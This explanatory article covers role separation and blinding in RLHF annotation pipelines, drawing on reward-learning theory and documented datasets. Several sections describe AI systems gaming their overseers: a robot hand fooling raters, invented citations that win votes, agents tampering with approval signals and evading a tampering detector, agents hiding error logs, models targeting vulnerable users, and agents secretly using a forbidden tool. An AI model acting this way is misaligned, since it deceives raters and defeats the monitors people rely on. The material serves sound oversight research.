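# Splitting demonstrator, labeler and judge roles in human feedback pipelines

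## The three roles and how a model can exploit the people who fill them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers apply it mainly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models first learn to predict text from a very large body of writing, which leaves them fluent but unreliable at following instructions. Human feedback then shifts them toward answers that people approve of. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) traces the current form of the method to 2017.

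People fill three roles in a human feedback pipeline. A *demonstrator* writes or edits example answers for the model to imitate. A *labeler* rates or compares the model's own answers, and those ratings become the training reward. A *judge* assesses the trained model or settles a dispute, and the verdict is not used in training. The word *rater* covers both labelers and judges. *Role separation* is the rule that nobody fills more than one of these roles on the same task. The hope is that a model that has adapted to one person's blind spots may fail to fool someone else.

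Human raters no longer provide the feedback at every stage of training, and they matter most where no program can check the answer. For reasoning tasks, rewards that a program can verify now dominate, according to *PaperGym* (2026), and some developers have a language model grade answers against a written list of criteria. A model in training can also exploit what those graders miss.

### From demonstrations to a finished model

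For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations, compared answers and carried out the main evaluations (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

The demonstrations came first and covered roughly 13,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, adjusting the model's parameters to make it more likely to produce similar text. At this stage a model can learn the demonstrator's tone, length, citation habits and factual mistakes, but it learns nothing yet about what the demonstrator would accept from someone else.

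That information arrives with the comparisons. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and since a ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, each one yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. The researchers used these to train a *reward model*, a separate network that gives every answer a single number, r. Training adjusts the numbers until they make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, on the assumption that

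$$P(\text{labeler prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

A has a 50% chance of being chosen when the scores are equal, and about a 73% chance when its score is 1 higher. The reward model receives the labeler's choice but not the reason for it, so anything that regularly influenced the choice can affect r, including things the labeler did not notice.

Ouyang and colleagues measured how much of this was specific to particular labelers. They split the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6% accuracy, so most of what they had learned carried over to new people. These results are consistent with the labelers sharing either sound judgment or a weakness.

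The next step involves no humans. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty grows as the model drifts from the version trained on demonstrations, so it keeps some of the demonstrator's habits. People then judge the model in the final evaluation. InstructGPT's main results come from judgments by the same team of contractors, but the researchers also hired a second group of *held-out judges*, people who had produced no training data.

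### Why exploitation needs no intent

A model exploits a rater when it earns approval through a weakness in that person's judgment rather than through a better answer. It can do this without scheming, because optimization raises the probability of whatever scored well. If a labeler approves a wrong answer because it reads smoothly, training rewards smoothness and treats that approval the same as one the labeler would defend on reflection. Casper and colleagues note that the reward model learns what people approve of, which is not always what is good, and that training can widen this gap.

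Their clearest case involves no language. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) trained a robotic hand to grasp an object in three dimensions, while the people giving feedback watched two-dimensional renderings. The hand learned to move between the viewers and the object instead of toward the object, which looked the same on a flat screen. The controller had no model of the raters. It learned this movement because they could not see depth and so approved of it.

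Models that write text can exploit raters in many similar ways. Developers often pay raters per example, which rewards haste. More time alone does not solve the problem, since Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common errors in preference data, including fluent but wrong answers that win comparisons and longer answers that look more helpful. Sycophancy, or flattering the rater, is a similar problem.

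### One contractor, then three people

Suppose the same contractor writes the demonstrations, labels the comparisons and judges the final model. When an answer names its sources in an assured tone, she believes it without opening them.

Her demonstrations are full of citations, so the model starts out citing freely. Imitation teaches it what citations look like much more readily than how to check them. Then she compares answers. Suppose she values each answer at its real quality plus a bonus of 2 for confident citations. A correct answer with a quality of 1 and no citations scores 1, while a wrong answer with a quality of 0 and invented citations scores 2. By the formula above, she picks the wrong answer about 73% of the time, and the reward model learns to do the same.

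Citations are now worth twice as much as correctness. The model will learn to provide both where it can, since a correct answer with citations scores 3. But on a hard question it may not be able to find the correct answer, while adding a citation takes only a few words, so it drifts toward inventing sources. At the end she reads the results, finds them well sourced and passes them, and the pipeline has shown no sign of trouble at any stage.

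Suppose she still writes the demonstrations, but people who open the sources do the other two jobs. The model still starts out citing freely. The new labeler gives no bonus for citations and picks the wrong answer only about 27% of the time. The reward model therefore stops rewarding citations as such, and optimization no longer strengthens the habit, although the penalty for drifting from the demonstrations may preserve some of it. The judge, who has seen none of this, opens a few sources and finds whatever remains of the habit.

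This went well because the careful people sat in the right chairs. Other arrangements turn out differently:

| Who trusts confident citations | Effect on training | Effect at the final judgment |
|---|---|---|
| One contractor in all three jobs | The model starts with the habit and the reward strengthens it | The flaw passes |
| Only the demonstrator | The model starts with the habit, but the reward does not strengthen it | The judge can find the remainder |
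| Only the labeler | The reward creates the habit or strengthens it | The judge can find it at full strength |
| Only the judge | Little or none | The judge may prefer a worse model |
| Three different people, all of them | Same as with one contractor | The flaw passes |

The last row is the most worrying because real voters show a weakness close to this contractor's. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who put their own questions to two anonymous chatbots with web search and chose the better answer. For a sample of about 800 conversations, they used an automated check to determine whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it, then estimated how strongly each kind of citation was associated with winning. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. These are correlations, and answers with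 many irrelevant citations may have appealed to voters for other reasons, but the gap is very small.

Researchers who compare scientific answers seem harder to impress with citations alone. *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers vote on such answers, reports that they clearly prefer relevant and correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of its comparisons, holding length and content constant. An answer with one standard deviation more citations relative to its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while a similar increase in the variety of its sources made it 1.8 points more likely to win. In a second dataset, of only 169 comparisons, PhD annotators penalized answers whose inline citations did not match the reference list. Annotators had access to the sources in both datasets.

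Still, a scientific subject does not guarantee careful votes. In comparisons of literature reviews, *OmniScientist* (2025) found that the number of citations nearly decided the vote, and that answers citing a few well-chosen works often lost. Using language models as raters does not solve the problem either. The four models that Hou and colleagues tried could not look anything up, and they favored varied citations more strongly than the researchers did. The same increase in variety raised an answer's chances by 1.8 points with the researchers and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the models. A second rater helps to the extent that they differ from the first on the point in question, and three contractors from one pool may not differ on it.

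### Prevention, detection and the rule from accounting

The example combines two benefits. If the labeler opens the sources, this prevents the flaw from entering the reward, so optimization can't amplify it. If the labeler trusts citations and the judge does not, the model learns the flaw at full strength, but someone outside training detects it. A separate judge provides only this second benefit. Developers may then collect new labels, retrain the model or hold it back. If they keep choosing whichever version the judge likes best, the judge's verdicts begin to shape the model much as labels do, and the model can pick up flaws that the judge misses.

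The intuition behind role separation comes from separation of duties, an old rule in accounting and computer security. *Separation of Duty (SOD)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, gives the principle that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system alone. For example, whoever authorizes a paycheck should not also prepare it. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* (2005) quotes the classic version by the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, who recommended locks that need two keys, so that one mistake or one disloyal keyholder cannot open them. Auditors also distinguish between preventing problems and detecting them. The US Government Accountability Office's rulebook for federal agencies, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), puts preventive controls ahead of detective ones.

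A dishonest clerk has to decide to steal, and GAO counts the prospect of detection and prosecution as a deterrent. Optimization works through thousands of answers and cannot be deterred, so detection loses that part of its value. GAO also warns that segregating duties cannot fully prevent abuse, because two employees may agree to cheat. In a feedback pipeline, two honest strangers can defeat this safeguard by making the same mistake.

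The analogy also has a structural limit. A fraudulent payment needs both signatures, but a bad habit can get into a model through either the demonstrations or the labels, so splitting those two jobs does not create a safeguard that requires both people's approval. Something like that safeguard exists only at the end, if the developers have bound themselves not to release a model that the judge rejects.

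### More raters and less information

Developers have two other measures that can look like role separation but serve different purposes. The first is to have several labelers compare the same pair of answers, then take the majority or an average. This reduces accidental errors. If each of five labelers errs on 30% of pairs, independently of the others, their majority errs on about 16%. It also helps against the rare malicious labeler. Casper and colleagues describe one who prefers harmful behavior whenever a certain trigger phrase appears. A separate judge who does not know the phrase will probably never test it, but other labelers on the same item can outvote the malicious one.

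Averaging doesn't remove a bias that runs in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues found such bias in the inconsistent answers in two RLHF datasets (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026). For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful.

The other measure is *blinding*, which means withholding from a person what others in the pipeline wrote, decided or saw. Three people can hold separate jobs and still read each other's messages. InstructGPT's researchers answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room, which probably made the labels more consistent but certainly made them less independent. Even a contractor who does all three jobs can work blind in some respects, for instance without knowing which of two answers came from the newer model.

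Withholding information from raters can go too far, because a rater who lacks the evidence can reward only appearances. One well-known experiment has been disputed for this reason. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that RLHF made a model more convincing without making it more correct. On questions about long stories, the rate at which time-limited evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1%. A re-examination on ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward model had never received the story. It scored only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could reward little besides persuasiveness. The answering model mostly got excerpts too short to contain the answer.

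With the full text restored, a newer base model and a few smaller fixes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model but the text still cut as before, it stayed near chance. The re-examination covered one of the original settings and did not repeat the tests on people, but the missing text had a large effect. Blinding is useful for hiding other people's opinions, but hiding the source material creates the weakness that a model can exploit.

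### What the annotators are for

The value of independence depends on what developers want from their annotators. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possibilities. On the *extension* view, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. The designers may choose annotators who agree with them and overrule those who don't. Coyne puts InstructGPT mostly in this category because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. On the *evidence* view, annotators supply information about something beyond the designers' opinion, such as whether a statement is true or whether a community would find it offensive. On the *authority* view, a representative group of annotators has standing to decide, much like a small legislature, and its decisions count because of who made them.

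Independence between annotators matters most on the evidence view, because two witnesses who have conferred may provide little more evidence than one. A shared chat room is good practice on the extension view because it spreads the designers' standard, but on the evidence view it loses information. Coyne criticizes an early Anthropic project for this reason. The project mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, but its Slack channel for hard cases diluted their judgments with the designers'. Coyne allows that the work may have required the channel. The authority view instead requires independence from the designers.

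Coyne recommends choosing between these views separately for each quality that annotators assess. Whether a cited page supports a claim is a matter of fact, so agreement between a labeler and a judge is more informative if they reached it separately than if they discussed the answer first. How long or warm an answer should be may be the designers' choice. If so, a judge who disagrees with them has not found a flaw in the model.

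## What formal models say about separating sources of feedback

A second source of feedback is useful only if it does not go wrong in the same way as the first. Formal models of reward learning can be used to work out exactly when that holds, though most describe an agent in a small artificial world and few describe a team of annotators. In these models, an agent moves between *states* (situations) and receives a reward in each. It learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions.

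### Why an agent cannot check its own reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the true reward of a state from the reward the agent observes there. A corruption function maps the true reward to the observed one, and this mapping can differ from state to state. In one example, a household robot steps into the shower and the water shorts out its reward sensor, which then shows the highest possible reading. The sensor works elsewhere, but the robot has only the readings, so it cannot tell whether the shower's true reward is high or the sensor is broken.

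This problem has no general solution. If any combination of true rewards and corruption is possible, no policy can get its worst-case regret (its shortfall from the best achievable reward) below half that of the worst policy. The proof assumes that true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and pairs each world with a mirror image in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that all the readings stay the same. The robot has identical experiences in both worlds, so it behaves identically in both. At each step its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so a higher reward in one means a lower reward in the other.

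Assuming that corruption is rare doesn't help much. Everitt and colleagues also consider a more cautious agent, which treats readings as evidence about the true reward rather than as the goal. Even in worlds with at most two corrupt states, this agent can suffer nearly the worst possible regret, because it can't learn from experience which states are corrupt.

Each state provides information only about itself, so if the reward observed in one state is inflated, observations from other states can't reveal the error. The contractor who trusted confident citations was in a similar position when she judged the model her own labels had shaped.

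### How many observers are enough

Feedback is *decoupled* when the agent can learn about a state's reward from another state. The robot might ask a person in the kitchen about the shower, or return to the laboratory for a careful evaluation. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two states, A and B, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one of them corrupts the observations made from it.

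| Type of feedback | Observed from A | Observed from B | Possible true rewards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A is 0 | B is 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | A is 0, B is 1 | A is 0, B is 1 | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, either reading could be false, but decoupled feedback lets the agent conclude that the answer is (0, 1). Any other answer would require both states to be corrupt, which the agent knows is impossible.

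The general theorem assumes that at most m states are corrupt. If the agent can travel between all the states, it can learn every true reward in finite expected time as long as it can observe each state from a state it knows to be safe or from more than 2m states. The second condition works by majority vote. At most m of the observing states are wrong, so at least m + 1 are right, and those all agree. The vote therefore needs three observing states if one may be corrupt, and five if two may be.

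The table's two observers fall short of that number, and the agent succeeded only because they agreed. Agreement among m + 1 observers is enough because at least one of them must be sound. If A and B had disagreed, the agent would have known that one was corrupt but not which. A pipeline with one labeler and one judge has the same limitation. When they disagree, the developers need a third opinion, or a person they already know to be reliable, to find out who is mistaken. On a factual question, one person who opens every source can outweigh any number who don't, as long as the developers know who that person is.

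This result is seriously limited when applied to people. The theorem ties corruption to where the agent observes from, regardless of what it observes. A broken sensor in the shower, for example, affects every observation made there and none made in the kitchen. Everitt and colleagues consider this natural for sensory faults, but they suggest that irrational people and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions. An invented citation, for instance, is part of the answer that every rater sees. If every rater trusts it, every observer is corrupt for that answer, and a larger panel won't help. The theorem also assumes that uncorrupted observers are exactly right, whereas honest human ratings vary.

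### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind turned decoupling into a practical training algorithm in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). They were concerned with agents that can influence their own feedback, such as an assistant that learns to change its users into people who give high ratings.

At each step their agent draws two actions from the same policy, independently of each other. It carries out one of them, a, and asks a supervisor about the other, k. Training then adjusts only the probability of k:

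$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

Here θ is the policy's parameters, α is the size of the adjustment and s is the current state. The gradient is the direction that makes k more likely, and d̃ is the approval score the agent receives, including any tampering. If k and a were always the same action, this would be an ordinary policy-gradient update.

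Suppose tidying a room deserves an approval score of 1 and pressing a button deserves 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to the next score. With ordinary feedback, pressing the button scores 10 and tidying scores 1, so the agent learns to press the button. Now suppose the action the agent takes and the action it asks about are drawn independently, and the agent takes each action half the time. The bonus then arrives on half of all steps, whichever action the query concerns. Queries about tidying score 6 on average and queries about the button score 5. Tidying still leads by 1 because the bonus raises both averages equally, adding only noise to the comparison.

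This depends on tampering adding the same amount to the score for every query. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score specifically for queries about themselves. Uesato and colleagues also assume that the supervisor can judge an action's long-term consequences accurately, because the agent looks no further ahead than the next approval score.

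The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an avatar collects apples. The positions of two blocks, which the avatar can push, encode the feedback score. Approval came from a previously trained network that was not designed to penalize tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the observed score ever differed from the correct one by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true reward |
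|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with feedback out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, since an agent that looks only one step ahead does not seek out the blocks. It still tampered when it came across them. Decoupling reduced tampering further, to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. In a second version of the algorithm, based on Q-learning, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%, still twice that rate.

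The detector caught all the tampering by an agent that had trained without it. When the researchers added its alarms to the reward, the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered without ending the episode 46% of the time. Uesato and colleagues point out that developers could instead use a detector to decide whether to deploy a system. A held-out judge does a similar job, so this result is a good reason to keep the judge's verdicts out of training.

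Decoupled approval separates queries from actions, but it does not require more than one supervisor. Its principle that an action should not affect its own evaluation also applies to splitting roles between people. If a chatbot flatters a user early in a conversation and the user then rates everything more generously, an outside labeler who was not flattered need not be as generous. The principle helps less with invented citations, because a labeler has to read an answer to judge it, which makes a misleading answer a self-aggrandizing action. Another drawback of decoupling is that supervisors must imagine the results of actions the agent never took.

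### Tricks that work on only some raters

Real raters differ, and a trick that wins over one may annoy another. Suppose it raises an answer's score by g with a vulnerable share q of the raters and lowers it by l with the rest. If training averages over everyone, the trick pays when

$$qg > (1-q)\,l, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad q > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

With g = 1 and l = 0.25, the threshold is q = 0.2. The trick loses an average of 0.125 per rating if 10% of raters are vulnerable and gains an average of 0.125 if 30% are.

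Compared with hiring one labeler at random from the same population, using a large pool protects against rare weaknesses but makes common ones almost certain to affect the feedback. When 10% of people are vulnerable, a single labeler has a 10% chance of rewarding the trick, and a large pool removes that risk. When 30% are vulnerable, a single labeler has a 70% chance of resisting the trick, but the pool will almost certainly reward it.

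Having several people rate each item moves the threshold. If five independent raters vote and their joint verdict brings the same gain or loss as before, the trick yields a net gain only when at least about a third of the population is vulnerable. This protection also requires the other raters to mark the trick down. If they merely fail to notice it, the loss l is zero and any vulnerable share is enough.

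Reward models learn from choices, so they do not average feelings exactly as in the example. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard preference learning combines raters with hidden differences by Borda count, a voting rule that in effect scores each option by how often it beats the others. However strong a preference is, it can win a comparison only once. With two answers and the choice formula used for reward models, the threshold in the example rises only from 0.20 to 0.21. But if g rises to 5, the threshold is about 0.05 with averaging and about 0.11 with choices. The paper proposes estimating a range of possible scores for each answer, which can reveal disagreement that a single number hides.

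These thresholds no longer apply if the model can tell the raters apart. It can then use the trick only where it works, gaining g each time and never losing l, so the trick yields a net gain for any q above zero. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found this with simulated users, 2% of whom were vulnerable. The model does not need to identify vulnerable raters perfectly. If 50 of 1,000 raters are vulnerable, and 40 of those 50 share a writing style with 95 of the others, then about 30% of the 135 people who write that way are vulnerable, which is above the threshold of 0.2.

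This is an argument for separating the person who writes the prompt from the person who rates the answer, even if the labeler's judgment is no better than the writer's. Someone who rates her own conversation has already given the model many clues about herself, while a labeler who compares answers to a stranger's prompt has given it none. Some clues can remain after the separation, for example if one labeler handles all the medical questions, so that the subject reveals who will rate the answers.

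### When the rater sees only part of what happened

Careful raters can also reward the wrong behavior if they have too little information. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a person who sees only a partial record of what an agent did, such as a log file. She forms a belief about the rest and prefers whichever behavior she expects to be better. RLHF then selects the policy that looks best to her on average, which may not be the best policy.

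In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward and a working CUDA installation adds another 10, while a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can add an option that discards error messages, so that a failure leaves the same log as no attempt. People may dislike concealment, so a hidden failure subtracts an additional r.

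Let p_H be the probability that the rater assigns to a hidden failure when the log contains nothing about CUDA. An open failure scores 1 − 5 = −4. A hidden failure looks to her like 1 − p_H(5 + r). Hiding therefore pays when

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

If r = 5 and the installation has a 50% chance of succeeding, an open attempt is worth 3.5 on average, and raters value it at 3.5. An attempt with errors hidden is worth only 1, but a trusting rater with p_H = 0.2 values it at 5, so training selects it. A more suspicious rater with p_H = 0.6 values it at 3, so training selects the open attempt instead.

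Lang and colleagues call this failure *deceptive inflation*, in which the selected policy makes the rater overestimate its performance more than the best policy does, and looks better to her. Suspicion can cause the opposite failure, *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up real value so that the rater underestimates its performance less. Suppose the installation has only a 20% chance of success. The agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1, but the suspicious rater takes the silent log as a sign of concealment and values it at −5. She correctly values an open attempt at −1, so training selects the attempt even though stopping is better.

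One theorem assumes that the observation depends only on what happened, with no randomness. Under that assumption, if RLHF prefers a worse policy to an optimal one, the policy it selects must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The model has a single rater who weighs probabilities consistently, which is an optimistic assumption about human raters. Adding more raters who read the same log would not remove the problem, because they would all lack the same information.

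Developers could try to correct for what the rater cannot see. If they knew her beliefs exactly, they could work out which values would explain her choices. In four small simulations, this approach found the best policy three times, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. However, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the hiding option, so no comparison of logs can show how the rater values each case.

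*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) makes the approach more realistic by describing beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. If the rater praises a grasp that never happened, her praise is treated as feedback on grasping, not on the movement that fooled her. The paper shows that the ambiguity disappears when her beliefs, taken across all observations, span every combination of features that can occur. The work is theoretical, and developers would still need to find out what raters believe.

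The alternative is to examine more of what happened. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave question-answering agents a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers. When they rewarded outcomes alone, three small language models went from using the tool in under 1% of cases to using it in nearly all. They then added a monitor that read the complete record and a separate verifier that checked its accusations. Tool use fell to about zero, but only if the monitor kept training along with the agent. With an untrained monitor of the same design, the three agents still used the tool in 25%, 48% and 97% of cases. For these monitors, which were also language models, access to the full record was not enough without training to detect the agent's cheating.

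### What blinding takes away

These results explain how blinding can make a person easier to exploit. Withholding part of the record leaves more room for concealment. It can be just as harmful to withhold knowledge of how the model tends to behave, because the person needs that knowledge to suspect a log that shows no output.

Suppose the demonstrator in the CUDA example has installed the software many times and knows the option that hides errors. Her p_H is 0.6, while a new labeler who has never done the task has a p_H of 0.2. If the demonstrator also labels, training selects the open attempt. If role separation gives the labeling to the newcomer and blinding keeps the demonstrator's experience from him, training selects concealment, even if he is just as careful as she is.

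Lang and colleagues note that a perfect reasoner who knew the agent's exact policy would give correct feedback on average, even without observing anything. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) similarly show in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that a person who knows an assistant's policy can form well-calibrated beliefs even when the assistant withholds information, although she will be less certain. No human rater knows a language model that well, but developers could tell labelers about the tricks they have found in earlier versions. They could still hide which model wrote which answer, which would preserve the useful part of blinding.

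More information is not always better, however. Emmons and colleagues prove that even an assistant that shares a person's goals may sometimes need to withhold information, for instance when a complete account would cause her to make more mistakes. A labeler facing thousands of lines of log may do better with a good selection, and some oversight schemes deliberately show each person only a fragment. The danger is in letting the model decide what to leave out.

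Using separate people is most useful when they see different evidence. For example, one labeler could read the installation log while another tries to run CUDA, with neither seeing the other's verdict. The second labeler would discover a hidden failure immediately. Two labelers who read the same log separately would satisfy the rule of role separation just as well, but both could still prefer the agent that hid its errors.

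## How annotation pipelines divide the work in practice

Developers divide annotation work mostly to get consistent labels, find people with the right skills or produce data for a particular model. InstructGPT's second group of judges comes closest to serving the purpose of role separation, because OpenAI hired them to see whether the model had merely adapted to the people who trained it.

Public documentation of annotation pipelines is incomplete. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Developers mostly describe what they asked annotators to do. They disclose much less about how they chose and trained them or filtered the data, and recent releases often leave out how the developers collected human feedback. The best-documented pipelines are therefore older ones and those behind datasets that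 companies publish for others to use.

### Who does what

Besides InstructGPT, two early examples are Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) and Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), both about the companies' own models. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) and *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) each describe a training dataset published by the chipmaker Nvidia. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) presents CheemsBench, a collection of human comparisons for testing Chinese-language reward models.

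| Pipeline | Who did what | What people saw of each other's work | Purpose of the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | One team wrote demonstrations, ranked answers and judged the model; a second group only judged | The main team shared a chat room with the researchers | To test the model on people who had not trained it |
| Anthropic's early helpfulness data | The same worker wrote the user's messages and chose between the answers | Workers could discuss hard cases on Slack | No split |
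| Llama 3 | The same annotator chose the better answer and could then edit it | The editor had made the choice herself | No split |
| HelpSteer2 | At least three people rated each answer, and the vendor's staff reviewed the ratings | Reviewers saw the ratings | Consistent ratings |
| HelpSteer3 | One pool wrote feedback and another edited the answers | Editors saw up to three people's feedback | Examples for two specialized models |
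| CheemsBench | Two people labeled each prompt, and several teams reviewed samples | Labelers worked blind at first; reviewers were only partly blind | Consistent labels |

InstructGPT's main team of labelers worked on both training and the final evaluations, but under different instructions. During training, they prioritized helpfulness. For the final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. New instructions can correct a difference in priorities, but they don't help a judge notice an error that she overlooked as a labeler. A second group of labelers, who came from the same vendors but hadn't taken the main team's screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the main team did.

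Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers, so labelers had to guess what a stranger wanted. Anthropic's workers asked the questions themselves, so they knew what they wanted, but their messages also gave the model clues about the people rating it.

For Llama 3, Meta combined labeling with part of the demonstrator's job. After choosing the better of two answers, an annotator could edit it, and Meta ranked the edited version above both originals. This is efficient because the annotator has just found the answer's faults, but it could also tempt her to choose whichever answer needs less work. Meta did use blinding in its human evaluations, where it hid the prompts from the teams that built the model.

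### HelpSteer3's critics and editors

Nvidia wanted one model that criticizes answers and another that revises them, so it collected examples of both from more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. Scale AI, a data-labeling company, recruited annotators for general, scientific and coding prompts, and a second vendor, Translated, recruited those for prompts in other languages.

In the first pool, three to five people wrote feedback on each answer. Each person also saw a second answer to the same prompt, so that minor faults would not look worse than they were. They wrote 2 to 10 sentences, starting with a rating on a five-step scale from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". They could search the internet but not use language models.

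The researchers kept the three most similar assessments of each answer and sent them to a separate pool of editors. They left out answers that most raters found perfect, since these needed no editing, and answers that most found useless, since these needed a complete rewrite. The editors had to revise each answer according to the feedback and write a summary of their changes.

In the early rounds, many editors changed what they personally thought needed changing, which Wang and colleagues call a common problem. Their data include 3,274 answers to general and scientific prompts that have both a rejected edit and an acceptable one. The finished set of edits for the same categories covers 6,044 answers, so rejected edits were fairly common.

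In one example, the prompt is "Tourism marriage" and the answer lists eight aspects of destination weddings. A feedback writer found some of the points too generic, including one about unique experiences. The acceptable edit removed that point and left the rest alone. The rejected edit also removed a point about the local economy, then added remarks on vendors' prices and symbolic ceremonies that nobody had asked for.

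The researchers inspected a sample of these disagreements and found that the feedback writers were right more often than the editors. They attributed this to incentives. An editor who admits that an answer has a serious flaw must then rewrite it, while a feedback writer can point out the same flaw without doing any extra work. Rejected edits shortened answers by an average of 122 characters, while acceptable ones lengthened them by 33, which fits this explanation because deleting text is easier than writing it.

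This evidence is only suggestive. The researchers do not report how often each side was right, and the wedding editor made extra work by adding material. The two pools also differed in location. For general prompts, 57% of the feedback writers were in the United States and 3% were in Mexico, while 40% of the editors were in the United States and 44% were in Mexico. Separately recruited groups may also have received different training or pay, which could cause disagreements.

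The incentive is still plausible, and it would affect a combined role even more. If one person both criticized and edited, every flaw she reported would create work for her, so she would have a reason not to look very hard. Splitting the jobs lets the critic report flaws without adding to her own work, and the flaws at least get written down. But the extra work then goes to the editor, who has a reason to ignore the criticism. To change that, a developer would have to pay for the extra time or check each edit against the feedback. Nvidia had the faulty edits redone.

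Even then, editors had some control over which criticisms survived. The researchers had no record of which comments an editor had used, so they used a language model to check whether the editor's summary addressed each one. They removed comments that the summary did not address and those that found nothing to improve, which left an average of 2.3 per edit. This filtering teaches the editing model to act on all the feedback it receives, but it also removes any correct criticism that editors ignored.

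After training on the human edits, the editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, which no human editor had done. Wang and colleagues suspect that copying scored well in training because human editors keep most of the original words. They used the rejected edits and unchanged answers to train a reward model to score good edits above both. After reinforcement learning with this reward model, the editing model stopped returning answers unchanged.

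The finished system allows a rough comparison between separate and combined roles, although models fill the roles instead of people. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult requests with answers judged by a GPT-4 model, one of Nvidia's models scored 85.0 without revision, 84.6 when it criticized and edited its own answers, and 87.0 with the dedicated critic and editor. The dedicated models had also learned from human examples, so this doesn't isolate the effect of separating the roles. The margins of error are also about 1.5 points either way. On an easier benchmark, self-editing did slightly better.

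Nvidia's in-house annotators also judged a larger version of the system, which drafts several answers and revises each of them. On 44 usable prompts, with the two answers shown in random order, they preferred the revised answer 16 times and the original model's 7 times, and saw no difference in the other 21 cases.

### Keeping the three raters who agree most

Nvidia began keeping the three most similar ratings with HelpSteer2, where raters scored answers from 0 to 4. Three people rated each sample for helpfulness, and if their scores differed by more than two points, two more people rated it. Samples averaged 3.41 raters each, which implies that about one in five needed the extra two.

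Wang and colleagues then kept the three ratings closest to one another. They dropped the roughly 10% of samples in which even those three were more than two points apart. Scale AI, which supplied the raters, also removed the work of people it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. Together, these filters excluded about half of all annotations.

Filtering ratings is useful because careless ones make it harder for a reward model to learn what a good answer looks like, and an outlier may come from someone who misread the question. In early HelpSteer3 data, when four raters found an answer perfect and a fifth found it only slightly helpful, the fifth was usually wrong. Like a majority vote, filtering also guards against the rare malicious labeler.

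A Llama 3 reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better answer. The same base model scored 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one rater per answer. The prompts and answers had also changed, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the filter.

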